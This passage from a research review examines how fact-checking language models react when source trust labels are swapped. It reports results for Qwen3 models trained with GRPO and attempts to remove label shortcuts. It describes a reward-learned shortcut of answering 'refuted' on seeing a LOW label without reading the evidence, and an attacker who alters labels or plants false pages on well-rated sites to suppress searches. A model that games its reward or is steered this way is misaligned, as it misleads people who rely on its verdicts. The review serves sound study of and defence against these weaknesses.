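Confidence and search requests each followed the contract in 49 of 50 comparisons. When the swap lowered trust, confidence fell and search requests increased, and when it raised trust, the opposite happened. The one exception involved only ten pairs of outputs.

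The verdicts often changed as well. The next table covers AVeriTeC with the neutral prompt and includes only cases where the model's confidence was at least 0.7 before or after the swap. A reversal is a change between "supported" and "refuted", and an abstention change is a change to or from "not enough information". Veri-R1 is an existing fact-checking model trained with reinforcement learning.

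| Model | All changed verdicts | Reversals | Abstention changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-4B after GRPO | 8.9% | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B after GRPO | 15.0% | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3% | 2.6% | 17.7% |

Across the six settings, the Qwen3 models changed 4% to 23% of their confident verdicts and Veri-R1 changed 16% to 50%. Veri-R1 had to use an unfamiliar prompt format, so its figures don't show how it would perform in its own system.

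Most changes were abstention changes. In one example, the claim is that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) removed thousands of gang members, and the evidence is two figures from ice.gov, 5,396 and 5,872. With HIGH labels, the 4B model trained with GRPO answered "supported" with a confidence of 0.95. With LOW labels, it answered "not enough information" with a confidence between 0.3 and 0.5, and asked for more search. The abstention contract requires this response, although it breaks the content contract.

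Reversing a verdict because a source's label changed is harder to excuse, though a model that keeps its verdict can still be wrong. Another claim is that people did not practise social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. One source reports that the church limited attendance because of social distancing, and a Facebook page reports that its senior pastor had referred to the practice. The model first answered "supported", which was wrong given this evidence. When the researchers raised Facebook's label from LOW to HIGH, it switched to the correct answer, "refuted". Its confidence was 0.95 both times.

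Su, Yang and Zhang argue that weighing sources by reliability can't explain most reversals. For the 4B model trained with GRPO, 74% of reversals occurred where the evidence included a HIGH source and no LOW one, so the swap lowered all the HIGH sources together. But that evidence could also include a MEDIUM source, which the swap leaves unchanged. If the MEDIUM source disagreed with the others, it would be the best-rated source after the swap, and it would be reasonable for the model to follow it. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

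Stating the contract in the prompt made results worse in 14 of 15 comparisons. For the 4B model trained with GRPO, the share of changed verdicts rose from 8.9% to 20.0%, almost entirely through abstention. The prompt told models not to let labels change the verdict, but it also told them to request more search "rather than committing to a definitive verdict" when only low-trust sources supported a conclusion. The second instruction is close to the abstention contract, so the models may have been following it.

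### How training can teach the shortcut

The GRPO reward had terms for correct formatting, the right verdict and the cited evidence, but none for trust. Even so, training the 8B model raised its rate of changed verdicts from 10.5% to 15.0% on AVeriTeC with the neutral prompt, and the rate also rose in the other five settings. Accuracy fell slightly, from 67.0% to 65.1%. Training had a small and mixed effect on the 4B model.

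A reward for correct verdicts can teach a model to use labels if they predict the verdict in the training data. Every claim with a LOW source was false in the researchers' training set of 311 claims. A model could judge all of those LOW-source claims correctly by answering "refuted" whenever it saw the label, without reading the evidence. GRPO would reinforce this shortcut as strongly as careful reading, because both earn the same reward for the verdict.

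However, this correlation doesn't explain the 8B result very well. It should have taught the model to switch to "refuted" when a label fell, but reversals became less common after training. The rate of abstention changes doubled, even though every training claim with the verdict "not enough information" had only HIGH sources.

A more likely explanation is that training made the model more prone to abstain in general. The researchers had resampled the claims so that "not enough information" was the right verdict for 30% of them, up from 14.5%. After training, the model gave that verdict on 26% of the AVeriTeC claims, compared with 16% before. If more of its verdicts were already close to abstention, a lower trust label would turn more of them into abstentions. Training on a dataset with no link between labels and verdicts would help distinguish these explanations, but nobody has reported that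 experiment.

### Attempts to remove it

Su, Yang and Zhang first tried adding trust-aware terms to the reward. The terms rewarded confidence and search requests that matched the sources' ratings, confidence that matched accuracy, and verdicts that agreed with a separate model's reading of the evidence. Early runs with one random seed looked promising, but over five runs the rate of changed verdicts for the 4B model was 9.7%, compared with 8.9% without the new terms, a difference within the margin of error. A version with an extra reward for abstaining on weak evidence scored 8.8%. All these terms score one set of labels at a time, so they can't detect whether a different set would have changed the verdict.

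A consistency reward does compare the two sets. The model answers with the original labels and with the swapped ones, and earns:

- +1 if both verdicts are right
- −1 if the verdicts differ
- 0 otherwise, so that abstaining both times earns nothing

This didn't reduce the changes either, at any of the three weights the researchers tried.

The best results came from trust-swap augmentation, which adds a copy of each training claim with its labels exchanged and the correct verdict unchanged. If the council's website supports the claim that the library opens on Sundays, the model has to answer "supported" whether the label is HIGH or LOW. After the swap, LOW labels no longer appear only with false claims. GRPO compares attempts only within each version, and the reward does not constrain confidence or search.

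| Setting (4B model) | Changed verdicts, ordinary GRPO | Changed verdicts, with swapped copies |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC, neutral prompt | 8.9% | 7.8% |
| AVeriTeC, contract prompt | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| CONFACT, neutral prompt | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| CONFACT, contract prompt | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| SciFact, neutral prompt | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| SciFact, contract prompt | 10.1% | 10.5% |

The reductions on AVeriTeC and CONFACT are statistically significant and amount to 7% to 35% of the original rates, but they are modest in absolute terms, at 11 to 17 fewer changes per 1,000 confident verdicts. Accuracy didn't fall in any setting, and on AVeriTeC with the neutral prompt, confidence and search still responded to the labels. The reduction in that setting also held in a test without labels, where the rate fell from 7.9% to 6.5%.

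The method reduced only abstention changes. Reversals stayed at 1.9% on AVeriTeC with the neutral prompt, and the 29 claims whose verdicts had previously changed most persistently still changed. The method had no detectable effect on the 8B model in any setting. The researchers had to train that model at a quarter of the smaller model's learning rate and kept the same 25 training steps, so it may have learned too little from the swapped copies.

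Swapped copies also train the model badly for real conflicts between sources. In the Pogba example, one copy would label the BBC LOW and Mehr HIGH, but the model would still have to agree with the BBC. It could learn to ignore ratings or to recognise the BBC by name, but not to use an accurate rating to settle a disagreement between two unfamiliar sources.

### Who sets the ratings

The labels in TRUSTSWAP came from a manual list of about 150 sites, then from Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of about 6,100 domains, and then from rules for unlisted .gov and .edu sites. Everything else was labeled UNKNOWN. Because the ratings cover whole websites, every Facebook post gets the same label.

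People who rate sources also make mistakes. Annotators for CONFACT rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, but they also trusted 69.8% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check flags as unreliable. Ge and colleagues filled gaps in the expert ratings with automatically generated ones, but this did not clearly improve results.

Other automatic ratings measure something different from accuracy. *AuthorityBench* (2026) rates web domains by PageRank, which depends on the links a site receives, and people and organisations by popularity. Filtering documents by authority improved answers to its 120 test questions, but a prominent site can still be wrong. *CrEst* (2025) rates documents by their agreement with others in the search results, so, like RA-RAG, it is vulnerable when most of those documents are unreliable.

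Su, Yang and Zhang assume that an attacker can change labels but not the text of any page. Such an attacker can make a true claim look unproven by lowering the rating of a good source, as in the ICE example. With the labels swapped across AVeriTeC, the 4B model trained with GRPO recognised 45.2% of true claims, down from 49.2%, while its accuracy on false claims hardly changed.

Raising a rating may be more dangerous, even if the model follows the content contract perfectly. The contract lets the model be more confident and search less when a source has a better label, so an attacker who gets a false page rated HIGH can discourage the search that would have exposed it. The attacker may not need access to the ratings, since a false page planted on a well-rated website inherits the site's label.

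### What SOAR tracks

*SOAR* (2026) trains search agents with a "source-consistent" reward, which could be mistaken for a reward for using reliable sources. It actually tracks whether an answer came from the model's memory or from a search. For each query, the program retrieves three passages and separately asks the model to list relevant facts from memory, without showing it the earlier reasoning. The agent sees both sets of information, and before answering it has to declare "internal" or "external" as its source. Before normalisation, the reward is:

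reward = right answer + 0.2 × correct format + 0.1 × match with the declared source

Suppose the library closes at four, the model remembers this, and the search returns only an old page that lists six. An agent that declares "external" and answers "six" earns 0.3, including full credit for matching its source. An agent that declares "internal" and answers "four" earns 1.3. The difference comes from the right-answer term. The match term would be the same for the old page, the library's own website and an attacker's page, because all three are external.

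Tracking the source is still useful. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the rate of fabricated evidence was 4.05% with SOAR, 6.75% with SOAR without the match term, and 16.08% with Search-R1. The agent can also learn from the right-answer term whether memory or search tends to be more accurate for a given kind of question.

In one experiment, the researchers replaced the correct passages with misleading ones in 5% of the training examples, choosing questions the model could answer from memory. The average score of SOAR's 7-billion-parameter agent fell from 44.8% to 42.9%, while Search-R1's fell from 41.5% to 37.6%. SOAR was therefore better at learning from slightly contaminated data. But because the contamination was in the training examples, the result doesn't show that the trained agent can recognise a false page. The researchers leave deliberate misinformation to future work.
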